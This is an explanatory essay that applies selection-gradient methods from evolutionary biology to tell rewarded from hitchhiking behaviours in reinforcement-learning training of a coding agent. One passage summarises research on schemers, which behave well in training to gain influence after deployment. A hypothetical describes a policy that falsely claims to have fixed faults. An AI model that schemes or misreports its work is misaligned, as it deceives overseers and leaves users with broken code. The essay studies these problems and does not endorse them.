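# Selection gradients and correlated responses: testing whether a trained policy's behaviour was rewarded or came along with one that was

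## How can a trait rise without being favoured?

A correlated response is a change in one trait that comes from selection on another, because the two traits share an inherited basis. Darwin noted in *The Origin of Species* that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, so a breeder who selects only for short beaks will also make the feet smaller. Someone who sees only that both shrank cannot tell which the breeder selected for. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced a regression that separates the traits selection favours from those that change only because they are correlated with favoured traits. AI systems that learn from reward present a similar problem, since training changes many of their behaviours at once. Nobody seems to have published the full regression on such systems, but relevant theory exists and researchers have run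 partial tests.

In an invented example, a company trains a coding agent, a language model that can read a software repository, edit files and run commands. The reward for each task depends on whether the code passes a hidden set of tests and on a mark from a reviewer model that reads the submission. After some weeks of training, the agent runs the project's tests before submitting, and writes long comments in the code, far more often than before. Which of these behaviours did the reward favour?

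The rise in testing seems easier to explain, since an agent that runs the tests catches some of its mistakes and passes more often. Long comments could have risen because the reviewer model gives commented code better marks, or because writing out a plan in a comment helps the agent get the code right. They may also have had no effect on the reward, and risen because whatever changed in the network to make the agent check its work also made it wordier. All of these explanations are plausible, but they need evidence, including the one for testing. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats the link between agents' own tests and their results as an open question. Its experiments let agents choose whether to write tests while repairing real software issues, and compared outcomes and resource use under different instructions about test-writing.

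The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Here the rule is a neural network, and its *parameters*, θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. An *episode* is one attempt at one task. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects in an episode, averaged over episodes. A *behaviour*, z, is a measured tendency of a policy, such as the share of episodes in which it runs tests before submitting, or the average length of its comments.

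Gradient training lets the policy attempt a batch of tasks, estimates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the return, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by Alex Mallen of that AI safety organisation, describes how the simplest methods hand out credit. They reinforce an action at time t in proportion to

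G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. (Mallen calls this sum the return as well, but it belongs to a single action.) Language models usually get one reward, at the end. Without discounting, every action in the episode then receives the same credit, the test run and the comment alike. For an action that makes no difference to what follows, this indiscriminate credit cancels out on average. In a finite run it may not cancel completely, so a behaviour can creep up by luck. The luck depends partly on the *seed*, the random number that fixes a run's initial parameters, its data order and its exploration.

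Besides rising by luck, a behaviour can rise more systematically by sharing parameters with one that was rewarded. A training step that makes testing more likely changes parameters on which commenting may also depend, so comments can increase even though the reward never depended on them. A behaviour that rises in this way is a *hitchhiker*. A *targeted behaviour* is one whose increase, with the other behaviours held fixed, raises the return. Real cases may well be mixtures, where a behaviour rises partly because it raised the return and partly through shared parameters.

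### Traits, fitness and shared genes

In the parallel biological vocabulary, a trait is a measurable feature of an organism, such as weight or boldness, and fitness is the organism's success in surviving and reproducing. Offspring inherit only some of the differences between individuals. For example, a bird that is heavy because it found a good feeding ground doesn't pass the extra weight on to its chicks. Selection therefore changes a trait in the next generation only if the trait varies, the variation is correlated with fitness, and offspring inherit some of it.

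Two traits have a genetic correlation when the inherited influences on them vary together. The correlation is their genetic covariance divided by the product of their genetic standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* describes two sources of such correlations. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits, for instance because it produces an enzyme with more than one target. In linkage disequilibrium, different genes affect each trait, but particular variants of those genes tend to be inherited together, often because the genes are close together on a chromosome. Migration and non-random mating can also keep such variants together.

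How long a correlation lasts depends on its source. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* notes that a correlation due to linkage can be broken up by recombination, the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations, or by a change in selection, whereas one due to pleiotropy persists. You can't tell which kind you have by measuring the traits alone. A parameter that affects both testing and commenting looks more like a pleiotropic gene than a pair of linked genes. In gradient training, the coupling matrix plays the role that genetic covariance plays in breeding. It records how far the same parameter changes move each pair of behaviours.

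### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober named the distinction at issue in the coding example. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he writes that there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection *for* the trait when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. The slogan from his 1984 book, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice?*, is that "selection of" does not imply "selection for".

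Sober illustrated the point with a toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of platforms with holes that get smaller towards the base, and balls of several sizes and colours inside. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a simpler version, in which a batch of marbles is poured through a filter with round holes. Every round marble is red and every square one is some other colour. Only red marbles get through, so there is selection of red marbles, even though the filter sorts for shape.

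Fodor used the example in an attack on Darwinism. He argued that claims about selection for a trait need either a mind that does the choosing or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists in nature. Sober answered that these are causal claims, made true or false by causal facts. A green round marble would have passed the filter, had there been one, because of how the holes work. This seems right, and it carries over to training, where we don't need to suppose that the reward function "intended" anything about comments. The test is whether longer comments would have raised the return with the rest of the policy unchanged.

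In the toy's batch of marbles, colour and shape are perfectly correlated, so no statistic on the marbles that passed could show which trait let them through. An investigator would have to examine the holes or add a green round marble. Likewise, if every policy that tests a lot also comments a lot, and to the same degree, their returns cannot show which habit was rewarded.

Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that biologists too often skipped the causal question. They complained that colleagues broke an organism into separate traits and then told an adaptive story about each. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces that unavoidably appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, the mosaicists filled these spaces so aptly that a visitor might think the spaces were built to hold the mosaics.

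One of Gould and Lewontin's biological examples is a study of bluebirds in which a researcher placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the females laid and twice after. The returning males became less aggressive towards the dummy and their mates over the three trials. He concluded that males guard against adultery while it can still reduce the number of offspring they father. Gould and Lewontin objected that the males may have recognised the dummy from earlier trials. The obvious check would have been to show it to a male for the first time after laying. When another team tried a similar experiment on a related species and found no guarding, it proposed a new adaptive story to explain the difference.

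Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider, among other alternatives, that a part's form might be "a correlated consequence of selection directed elsewhere". They cite Russell Lande's finding, drawn from breeding experiments on mice, that selection on body size alone also changed brain size, with a slope of 0.35. If the slope is read as an allometric exponent, a body 10% larger came with a brain about 3% larger. They also list random drift, whose rough counterpart in training is a lucky seed.

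Lande and Stevan Arnold took up the complaint four years later. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023), a review of the work that followed, shows that they meant their method as a direct reply. Lande and Arnold proposed measurement in place of invented scenarios, writing that "the essential fact is that selection and adaptation can be measured." Their regression relates fitness to several traits at once, so each trait's slope is estimated with the other measured traits held fixed.

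Lande and Arnold also separated selection from inheritance. Selection acts on the existing organisms, whatever their genes, and inheritance then affects how the next generation differs. A trait under strong selection won't evolve if offspring don't inherit it. A full account of the coding agent's long comments therefore has to show which behaviours raised the return and how that pressure changed behaviour through the shared parameters. Lande and Arnold's method is a serious answer to Gould and Lewontin, but Svensson notes that it drew philosophical and statistical criticism and that some of the debate about causation continues.

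### Training as selection

Alignment researchers began using the language of selection because they wanted to predict what would drive a model's behaviour after release. This is difficult because models that act alike in training may do so for different reasons. Reinforcement learning, or training on reward, can be compared to natural selection because it tries out behaviours and strengthens those that score well. Mallen's *behavioral selection model*, which predates his *Fitness-Seekers*, makes the comparison explicit. Its units of selection are cognitive patterns, which are whatever inside the network drives a kind of behaviour, including motivations.

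The fitness-like part of the model concerns the consequences of a pattern's actions. Mallen draws a causal graph from a pattern's actions in training to its influence on the deployed system, then looks for patterns whose actions bring about their own survival. He finds several kinds that do about equally well. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or something close to it. Schemers want influence after deployment to pursue some further goal, and behave well in training to get it. "Kludges" are bundles of narrower motives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

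All of these can score close to the maximum, so their consequences are not enough to predict which one training will produce. Mallen therefore adds what he calls implicit priors, the tendencies of the learner that make some patterns more likely than others at equal fitness. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop pretending to cooperate, and circuitry that is never used in training might weaken. Mallen presents these as arguments about what seems likely.

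*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the model in one sentence: a cognitive pattern that correlates with high reward will increase during training. In Sober's terms that describes selection of the pattern. As worded, it covers a hitchhiker and a targeted pattern equally, which makes it a poor guide to telling them apart. (The post sets subtler mechanisms aside.) It does contain a small mathematical model in which the role of the starting point is easy to see. Suppose that on some task the policy reasons about reward with probability p, and that its expected reward is s₁ when it does and s₀ when it doesn't. Its overall expected reward is

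J = p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀.

The model expresses p through a sigmoid, so training acts on the log-odds of p. The slope of J with respect to those log-odds is p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀), a derivation added here for illustration. The gap s₁ − s₀ is the pattern's advantage, and p(1 − p) depends only on how common the pattern already is. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand, so with the same advantage, the slope is about 250 times smaller for the rare pattern. In the post's simulations, a smaller initial p meant that training needed a wider variety of tasks before reasoning about reward won out.

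The post's author warns against taking the details seriously, and lists as one unrealistic assumption that the skill of reasoning about reward and the task-specific skills do not affect one another. Hitchhiking requires some dependence of this general kind, where one behaviour changes because another did. A learner's prior tendencies could well include it. If the coding agent's starting network already ties carefulness to wordiness, perhaps because careful programmers wrote much of the well-commented code it learned from, then rewarding care could also make the agent wordier.

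### When the reward changes

Whether the comments were targeted or hitchhiked matters if the company changes the reward. Suppose it drops the reviewer model and counts only the hidden tests. If the comments had increased because the reviewer rewarded them, they no longer earn that reward, and further training will tend to reduce them if they take extra time or computation. If they had hitchhiked on testing, they will probably stay, because testing is still rewarded.

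Or suppose the company keeps the reviewer but starts running the project's tests automatically and showing the agent the results, so the agent gains nothing by running them itself. Testing should then decline if it lowers the agent's reward at all. Hitchhiking comments may decline with it, provided the coupling still holds, whereas comments that earned marks themselves could remain because the reviewer would still reward them. Before either change, the agent's behaviour would have looked the same whether the comments were hitchhiking or rewarded.

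The stakes are low with comments, but they would be higher if the trained policy more often claimed, in its summaries of finished work, to have fixed faults that are still there. A developer who assumes that false claims were rewarded will search the grader for a flaw that rewards them. If the claims rose only because they were linked to a confident style that did earn reward, the developer won't find one. The developer could add a penalty for false claims, but the reward for confidence would still push them up through the parameters the two traits share.

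## How does the Lande–Arnold regression separate direct from indirect selection?

The data for Lande and Arnold's regression are measurements of several traits and of fitness, taken on the same individuals within a single generation.

### Selection on one trait

*Armidale Practical Materials* (Morrissey 2020), a set of worked statistical exercises, uses records of 213 female lambs of the Soay sheep, a breed that lives unmanaged on the Scottish islands of St Kilda. In August of their first year, the lambs had a mean mass of 12.35 kg. Those that survived the following winter had a mean August mass of 12.74 kg. The difference of 0.39 kg is the *selection differential*, S. It arises because heavier lambs survived more often, not because any lamb gained weight.

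To write this generally, let W be an individual's fitness, which might be 1 for a survivor and 0 for an animal that dies, or a count of its offspring. *Relative fitness*, w, is W divided by the population's mean fitness. If half the animals survive, each survivor has a relative fitness of 2 and each dead animal has 0, so relative fitness always averages 1. The mean of the trait after selection is an average in which each individual counts in proportion to its relative fitness:

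z̄* = E[wz],

where E means the average over everyone present before selection. Since E[w] = 1, the change in the mean is

S = z̄* − z̄ = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = Cov(w, z).

Rogers (2023, *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*) credits this link between selection and covariance to George Price, who published it in 1970. The link holds for any distribution of the trait and any relationship between the trait and fitness.

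The same generality makes S a poor guide to what selection favoured, because a covariance doesn't depend on why two quantities vary together. The surviving lambs' hind legs were also 1.5 mm (0.16 of a standard deviation) longer than average. But long-legged lambs tend to be heavy, and perhaps only their weight helped them survive.

### Two correlated traits

CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, an online note to an evolution textbook, gives a simple case. Suppose larger bodies help animals survive, and tail length has no effect. If larger animals also have longer tails, the survivors will have longer tails on average than the original population. The task is to infer from such data that tail length itself had no effect on survival.

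Call body size z₁ and tail length z₂, and fit relative fitness as a linear function of both:

w = 1 + β₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + β₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + ε.

The slopes β₁ and β₂ are the *selection gradients*, and ε is whatever the two traits don't account for. Least squares chooses the slopes that make the squared errors as small as possible, and this leaves ε uncorrelated with both traits. Taking the covariance of each side with z₁, and then with z₂, therefore gives

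S₁ = β₁P₁₁ + β₂P₁₂

S₂ = β₁P₁₂ + β₂P₂₂.

Here P₁₁ and P₂₂ are the variances of the two traits and P₁₂ is their covariance. The change in tail length has a direct part, β₂P₂₂, and an indirect part, β₁P₁₂, which comes from selection on body size. For any number of traits, the equations become S = Pβ, where P is the trait covariance matrix. Solving for β gives β = P⁻¹S.

The solution is easier to read if each trait is in units of its own standard deviation. The variances are then 1 and the covariance is the correlation, r, so

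β₁ = (S₁ − rS₂) / (1 − r²)

β₂ = (S₂ − rS₁) / (1 − r²).

β₁ is the slope of relative fitness on body size with tail length held fixed. We can show this by predicting each animal's body size from its tail length, with both traits measured from their means. The remainder, z₁ − rz₂, is how much larger the body is than predicted, and it is uncorrelated with tail length. Its covariance with relative fitness is S₁ − rS₂ and its variance is 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives β₁, so β₁ is the slope of relative fitness on the part of body size that tail length cannot predict. Statisticians call this slope a partial regression coefficient.

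An invented example shows how far S and β can diverge. Suppose the correlation between body size and tail length is 0.6 and the gradient for body size is 0.5. If tail length has no effect on fitness (β₂ = 0), then S₂ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the survivors' tails are still longer on average by 0.3 of a standard deviation. If longer tails are mildly harmful (β₂ = −0.2), the survivors' tails are still longer, by 0.1. The average tail gets shorter only when β₂ falls below −0.3.

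As r approaches 1, the denominator 1 − r² approaches zero, and when r reaches 1 the gradients can't be calculated. The red marbles are an example of this, because their colour and shape coincide and leave nothing to compare. When r is below 1, correlation between the traits makes the gradient estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Morrissey demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 50 individuals, in which two traits had a correlation of 0.8 and true slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The estimates averaged 0.496 and −0.495, but individual estimates typically missed by about 0.26, compared with 0.15 for a third trait only weakly correlated with the other two.

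The regression separates direct from indirect selection only among measured traits, so an unmeasured trait that affects fitness can still distort a gradient. A gradient also leaves out any benefit a trait brings by changing another trait in the regression.

### Bugs, lambs and finches

Lande and Arnold tried the method on pentatomid bugs (shield bugs) that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Holsinger (2017) reproduces the results in *Selection on multiple characters*. Of 94 bugs, 39 were alive and 55 dead, so a survivor's relative fitness was 94/39, or about 2.4. The table gives both measures in standard deviation units, with standard errors for the gradients. The scutellum is the shield-shaped plate on the bug's back.

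| Trait | Selection differential, S | Selection gradient, β |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.19 |
| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

The survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average, yet the gradient for the thorax is strongly positive. A bug with a larger thorax was more likely to survive than another with the same head, scutellum and wing measurements. Large thoraxes generally came with long wings, though, and long wings went with a much lower chance of survival. Thorax and wing length had a correlation of 0.71. Putting the published correlations and gradients into S = Pβ shows how the effects almost cancel:

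S_thorax ≈ 0.58 + 0.71(−0.74) + 0.59(−0.17) + 0.72(−0.03) ≈ −0.07,

which is close to the measured −0.06. Anyone who looked only at the average thorax before and after the storm would have concluded that its size hardly mattered. The gradient implies that one extra standard deviation of thorax, with the other measurements unchanged, raised a bug's chance of survival by about 24 percentage points (0.58 times the overall survival rate of 41%).

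The scutellum is a less certain case. Its average clearly fell, but its gradient is only about one standard error from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.46 to 0.12. That interval includes fairly strong direct selection for a smaller scutellum, so we can't conclude that the scutellum shrank because of its correlation with the wing. A gradient that is indistinguishable from zero is evidence that a trait was carried along only if its interval also excludes effects large enough to matter.

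Leg length in the Soay lambs raises the same difficulty. When Morrissey regressed survival on mass, leg length and horn length together, the gradient was 0.19 for mass and only 0.04 for leg length, compared with a differential of 0.16 for leg length. At face value, about three quarters of the shift in leg length came from selection on the other traits, mostly on mass. The standard error of the leg-length gradient is about 0.06, however, so the interval includes both zero and nearly the whole differential. Indirect selection is the more likely explanation, but a sample of 213 lambs is too small to confirm it.

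The choice of units also affects how weak the selection on leg length appears. Leg length varies much less than mass, with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean compared with 18%, so a change of one standard deviation in leg length is a small proportional change. In proportional terms, 1% more leg length raises expected fitness by 0.67% and 1% more mass raises it by 1.07%. Standard deviation units measure how much of the variation in fitness goes with a trait in this population, whereas proportional units measure how steeply fitness responds to the trait. Morrissey prefers proportional units for comparing steepness, and in those units the lambs' leg length looks much less like a trait that merely came along with mass.

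The best-known application of the regression is to the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, in the Galápagos. In 1977 a drought killed most of them. The birds ate the small seeds first, so those still alive later had to crack larger ones. CSHL Press reports that every trait the researchers measured rose substantially among the survivors, but that direct selection, as measured by the gradients, mainly favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks. The researchers found no evidence of direct selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it was correlated with those traits.

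Beak width is a stranger case. Price, Grant and Gibbs (1984), in *Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches*, compared the drought with two later periods of high mortality, in 1980 and 1982. Beak depth and body weight were commonly under direct selection to increase. Beak width, to their surprise, was under direct selection to *decrease* in all three periods. Width probably rose in 1977 all the same, since the survivors had larger beaks overall. For this to happen, the indirect pressure had to outweigh the direct pressure. Ignoring beak length, and in standard deviation units,

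S_width = β_width + r_wd β_depth + r_wm β_weight,

where r_wd and r_wm are width's correlations with depth and weight. With invented gradients of −0.3 for width, 0.5 for depth and 0.3 for weight, and correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, the width differential is −0.3 + 0.40 + 0.21 = 0.31. So survivors' beaks would be wider even though, at a given depth and weight, a narrower beak was better.

A negative gradient like this depends heavily on the minority of birds whose beaks were narrow for their depth, so in a single drought it might have arisen by chance. But it recurred in three periods, which makes chance a poor explanation, although an unmeasured trait could have biased the regression each time.

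Lande and Arnold said clearly that their analysis identifies the targets of selection but not its agent. The bug regression doesn't explain why long wings were dangerous in a storm. For the finches, researchers had separate evidence that birds with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds, which makes a causal reading of the beak-depth gradient much more convincing than it would be from the gradient alone.

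### Curved relationships

Lande and Arnold's other dataset came from Hermon Bumpus, who collected house sparrows after a severe winter storm in New England in 1898. Memorial University's *Stabilizing selection on English Sparrows* reports that 72 of the 136 birds recovered and 64 died. Svensson reports gradients between −0.27 and −0.52 for measures of size, so smaller birds did better. Memorial University's account stresses that measurements varied more among the birds that died. This suggests that birds at both extremes did badly, which a single straight line cannot represent.

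For such cases the regression can include squared and product terms. With two traits measured from their means, it is

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε.

The *quadratic gradients* γ₁₁ and γ₂₂ measure curvature. A negative value means that fitness curves downwards, as it does around an intermediate best size (stabilising selection). A positive value means that fitness curves upwards, so extremes tend to do better than the middle (disruptive selection). The remaining coefficient, γ₁₂, measures whether particular combinations of the traits do well. For example, an animal might benefit from a long tail only if it also has a large body.

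Ordinary statistics software fits the squared terms without the factors of one half, so their coefficients must be doubled. If q₁₁ is the fitted coefficient for z₁², then γ₁₁ = 2q₁₁. The product term needs no doubling. For *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008) asked researchers who had published in *Evolution* between 2002 and 2007 whether they had doubled their coefficients. In 25 of the 32 papers whose method could be confirmed, they had not, so they reported half the true curvature.

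This error can change the apparent shape of selection. In an example from Stinchcombe and colleagues, the fitted coefficients are −0.10 for each squared term and −0.15 for the product, and the linear gradients are zero. When both squared gradients are negative, the surface has a peak if γ₁₁γ₂₂ exceeds γ₁₂², and a saddle if it is smaller. If the squared-term coefficients aren't doubled, γ₁₁γ₂₂ is 0.01 and γ₁₂² is 0.0225, so the average individual appears to be at a saddle, where some combinations of more extreme traits would do better. Doubling them raises γ₁₁γ₂₂ to 0.04, which shows that the average is at a peak.

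### What requires a normal distribution

The equations S = Cov(w, z) and β = P⁻¹S do not require the traits or fitness to be normally distributed. The gradients are the slopes of the best-fitting flat surface. This matters because survival takes only two values and offspring counts are usually skewed. In another of Morrissey's simulations, with samples of only 40 animals and fitness measured in small whole numbers, estimates of a true gradient of 0.5 averaged 0.49. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.4% of the time.

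Normality matters for a stronger interpretation of β, as the average steepness of the true fitness surface. Suppose relative fitness is some curve w(z), and the trait has a normal density f(z) with variance P. The normal density has the special property that (z − z̄)f(z) = −P f′(z). Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

S = ∫ w(z)(z − z̄)f(z) dz = P ∫ w′(z)f(z) dz.

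Dividing by P shows that β is the slope of the curve averaged over the population. With several traits, the same result requires the traits to be jointly normal. For other distributions, the slope of the best-fitting line can differ from the curve's average slope.

A skewed trait can produce a nonzero gradient when selection has no overall direction. Suppose fitness is highest at the population mean and falls with the square of the distance from it, so that w = a − c(z − z̄)² with c positive. Then Cov(w, z) = −c E[(z − z̄)³]. The expectation is zero for a symmetrical trait and positive for one with a long upper tail. In the second case the regression gives a negative gradient, because the few individuals far out in the tail have very low fitness. Bonamour, Teplitsky and colleagues show mathematically that when environmental effects are skewed, such a gradient, opposite in sign to the skew,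 can persist at evolutionary equilibrium, where it causes no change in the mean.

When traits are skewed, adding squared terms can also change the linear gradients, which it would not do on average if the traits were jointly normal. In the Soay data, including the squared and product terms nearly doubled the gradient for leg length, from 0.04 to 0.08, though neither value is clearly different from zero. Fitting both versions is still worthwhile before deciding that a trait has no direct effect.

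### From selection to the next generation

Survivors with longer tails won't necessarily have offspring with longer tails. Holsinger writes each measurement as z = x + e, where x is the inherited contribution and e is the environmental one. If these are independent, the trait covariance matrix is P = G + E, where G is the genetic covariance matrix, computed from the inherited contributions, and E is the covariance matrix of the environmental ones.

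Offspring inherit x and not e, so the response depends on how far selection has moved the average of x. The covariance between x and z is G, and the regression of x on z therefore has slopes GP⁻¹. When selection moves the measured traits by S, it moves the inherited contributions by GP⁻¹S. The change in the average traits from one generation to the next is

Δz = GP⁻¹S = Gβ.

This is the breeder's equation for several traits. It assumes that x has a linear relationship with z (joint normality would guarantee this), that environmental variance is the same for every genotype, and that the environment does not itself shift the average in the next generation. For one trait it becomes h²S, where the *heritability* h² = G/P is the inherited share of the trait's variance. For two traits,

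Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

If β₂ is zero, the second trait changes only through the correlated response, G₁₂β₁. Holsinger reports Arnold's estimate of G for vertebra counts in garter snakes, based on about 1,000 young of 100 mothers. The genetic variance was 35.5 for body vertebrae and 37.3 for tail vertebrae, and the covariance was 11.4. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra body vertebra raises relative fitness by 0.02 and that tail vertebrae have no effect on fitness. The next generation should have, on average, 0.71 more body vertebrae and 0.23 more tail vertebrae.

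The indirect change within a generation depends on P₁₂, but the inherited change depends on G₁₂, which can be very different. Suppose two traits, measured in standard deviations, have gradients of 0.3 and 0 (these numbers are also invented). If good feeding grounds enlarge both traits but no genes affect both, P₁₂ might be 0.6 while G₁₂ is zero. The second trait's mean then rises by 0.18 among the survivors but doesn't change in their offspring. If instead genes make the traits vary together and the environment makes them vary in opposite directions, G₁₂ might be 0.3 and E₁₂ −0.3, so that P₁₂ is zero. The second trait's mean then stays the same among the survivors but rises by 0.09 in the next generation.

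An observer who wants to know why a trait has risen over generations therefore needs both β and G. Schluter and Smith (1986), in their work on song sparrows, note that the response to selection is predictable only when the genetic variances and correlations are known. Lande also needed them for the reverse calculation, inferring past selection from accumulated change.

Even high heritabilities are not enough to predict how each trait will respond to selection. The NCSE, an American organisation that promotes the teaching of evolution, reports that inherited differences account for about 65% of the variance in the finches' beak length and as much as 90% for beak depth. Those figures are the diagonal entries of G divided by those of P, and they leave the covariances unknown. Multiplying each trait's S by its own heritability gives the right response only in special cases, such as when every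 entry of G is the same fraction of the matching entry of P. The finches' unequal heritabilities rule out that case. If beak length had no direct effect on survival in the drought, its inherited response would have depended on its genetic covariances with depth, weight and any other selected trait.

### How strong is selection usually?

The gradients Lande and Arnold estimated in 1983 were surprisingly large. A gradient of −0.74 means that relative fitness falls by 74% of its average for each standard deviation increase in the trait. Svensson recalls that many biologists at the time doubted that selection was so strong, and that Lande and Arnold wondered how populations could survive it for long. They suggested that most directional selection happens in short bursts of mortality, such as those caused by storms, with weak or no selection in between.

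Later surveys found smaller values. Svensson cites an average strength of 0.16, in standard deviation units, from Kingsolver and colleagues' 2001 survey of published gradients, but this figure is the median size of the gradients, ignoring their sign. Even this is probably too high, because sampling error inflates any summary that ignores sign. If every true gradient were zero and every estimate had a standard error of 0.18, like those in the bug study, half of the estimates would be larger than 0.12 in size.

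Studies that measure the same population repeatedly can help separate real selection from this noise. A few of them suggest that the mean gradient could be as low as 0.05, which Svensson still considers strong in evolutionary terms. With a heritability of one half, a gradient of that size would move a trait by one standard deviation in about 40 generations. Morrissey and Hadfield (2012), in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, reanalysed data that had seemed to show selection changing greatly from year to year, and found that its strength and direction were remarkably constant after they allowed for sampling error. That weakens the idea that selection comes mainly in bursts, though Svensson regards the question as open.

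A sample of 94 storm-struck bugs was too small to detect a gradient of 0.05. For such a gradient to be just distinguishable from zero, a standard error of 0.18 would have had to fall to 0.025. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that would have taken nearly 5,000 bugs.

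## What takes the place of inheritance when a policy is trained?

In the breeder's equation, Δz = Gβ, the genetic covariance matrix G converts the selection gradient β into the change in traits in the next generation. A policy in training has no offspring. Each training step slightly changes its parameters, so a behaviour can change only to the extent that it depends on the parameters that changed. This dependence takes the place of inheritance, and a short calculation expresses it as a matrix that can be used in place of G.

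### The coupling matrix

Each behaviour z_j has a gradient with respect to the parameters, a list of numbers giving how fast z_j rises as each parameter increases. Stack these lists as the rows of a matrix A, with one row per behaviour and one column per parameter. A small change Δθ in the parameters then changes the behaviours by approximately AΔθ. A plain gradient step is Δθ = η∇J, where ∇J is the gradient of the return J and η is the step size, so

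Δz = ηA∇J.

Now suppose that the parameters affect the return only through the measured behaviours. Let β_i be the slope of the return on behaviour i with the other behaviours held fixed. By the chain rule, ∇J = Aᵀβ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Therefore

Δz = ηAAᵀβ = ηKβ, where K = AAᵀ.

Each entry in the coupling matrix K is the inner product of two behaviours' gradients, found by multiplying the gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. The entry is positive if the same parameter changes tend to raise both behaviours, and negative if changes that raise one tend to lower the other. It is zero if the behaviours depend on different parameters or if their shared effects cancel. Writers on AI alignment have also called this inner product the *neural tangent covariance*, by analogy with genetic covariance.

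(Lande and Arnold's β uses relative fitness, whereas here it is in units of return. Dividing by the average return would only rescale η, but a return can be zero or negative, so the raw slope is safer.)

The change in behaviour j splits into two parts:

Δz_j = ηK_jjβ_j + η Σ_{i≠j} K_jiβ_i.

The term with β_j is the direct effect of selection on the behaviour. The sum over the other behaviours is the correlated response.

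Suppose a coding agent has only three parameters. The gradient of its testing is (3, 1, 0) and the gradient of its commenting is (2, 0, 1), so both depend on the first parameter. The self-coupling is 9 + 1 = 10 for testing and 4 + 1 = 5 for commenting, and the coupling between them is 3 × 2 = 6. If β is 0.5 for testing and zero for commenting, and η is 0.01, one step raises testing by 0.05 and commenting by 0.03. The whole rise in commenting is a correlated response. If long comments lowered the return, with β = −0.2 for commenting, the direct term for commenting would be −0.01, but commenting would still rise by 0.02 because of its coupling to testing.

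The assumption that the return depends only on the measured behaviours is never quite true. Let r be the part of ∇J that acts through everything else. The step then changes the behaviours by ηKβ + ηAr, where ηAr is a correlated response to whatever was not measured. Defining β as K⁻¹A∇J hides this second term and makes Δz = ηKβ true by construction, but β then includes the effects of the unmeasured behaviours, just as a regression slope does when an important trait is missing.

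### Rare behaviours have little room to move

A behaviour's self-coupling depends on how common the behaviour is. In the simplest case, a policy does something with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), where w is a single adjustable weight. The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), and the self-coupling is the square of that slope, p²(1 − p)². This is 0.0625 when p is 0.5 and about 0.000001 when p is 0.001. With the same β, the probability of the rarer behaviour changes more than 60,000 times more slowly.

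In the toy model of reward-seeking described earlier, the slope of the return with respect to the log-odds had a factor of p(1 − p). The factor appears a second time here because the change in the log-odds has to be converted into a change in p. Under natural selection, the response shrinks less as a trait becomes rare, because the factor appears only once. If a fraction p of a population carries a trait, the trait's variance is p(1 − p), which is only about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

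The same arithmetic applies to hitchhiking. Suppose a rare behaviour (p = 0.001) and a common one (p = 0.5) both depend on w, each with its own fixed offset. Their coupling is the product of their slopes, about 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025, which is 250 times the rare behaviour's self-coupling. If the return rewards both equally, nearly all of the rare behaviour's early rise is a correlated response to the common one. Even if the overlap were only 1% as strong, the correlated response would be 2.5 times the direct effect. Real behaviours depend on many weights, and how much they overlap has to be measured. Still, when a nearly absent behaviour begins to appear, coupling to something common is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a behaviour already in regular use.

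### From the Price equation to a training step

The resemblance between Gβ and ηKβ has a deeper source than notation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats natural selection and most training algorithms as cases of a single law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric, M, is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as momentum left over from earlier steps. The noise, ξ, averages to zero.

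Frank's derivation starts with a population of alternative parameter vectors. An update changes the frequency of vector i from q_i to w_iq_i, where w_i is its relative fitness. The population's average vector can move because the frequencies change or because the vectors themselves change, and the Price equation separates these two causes:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

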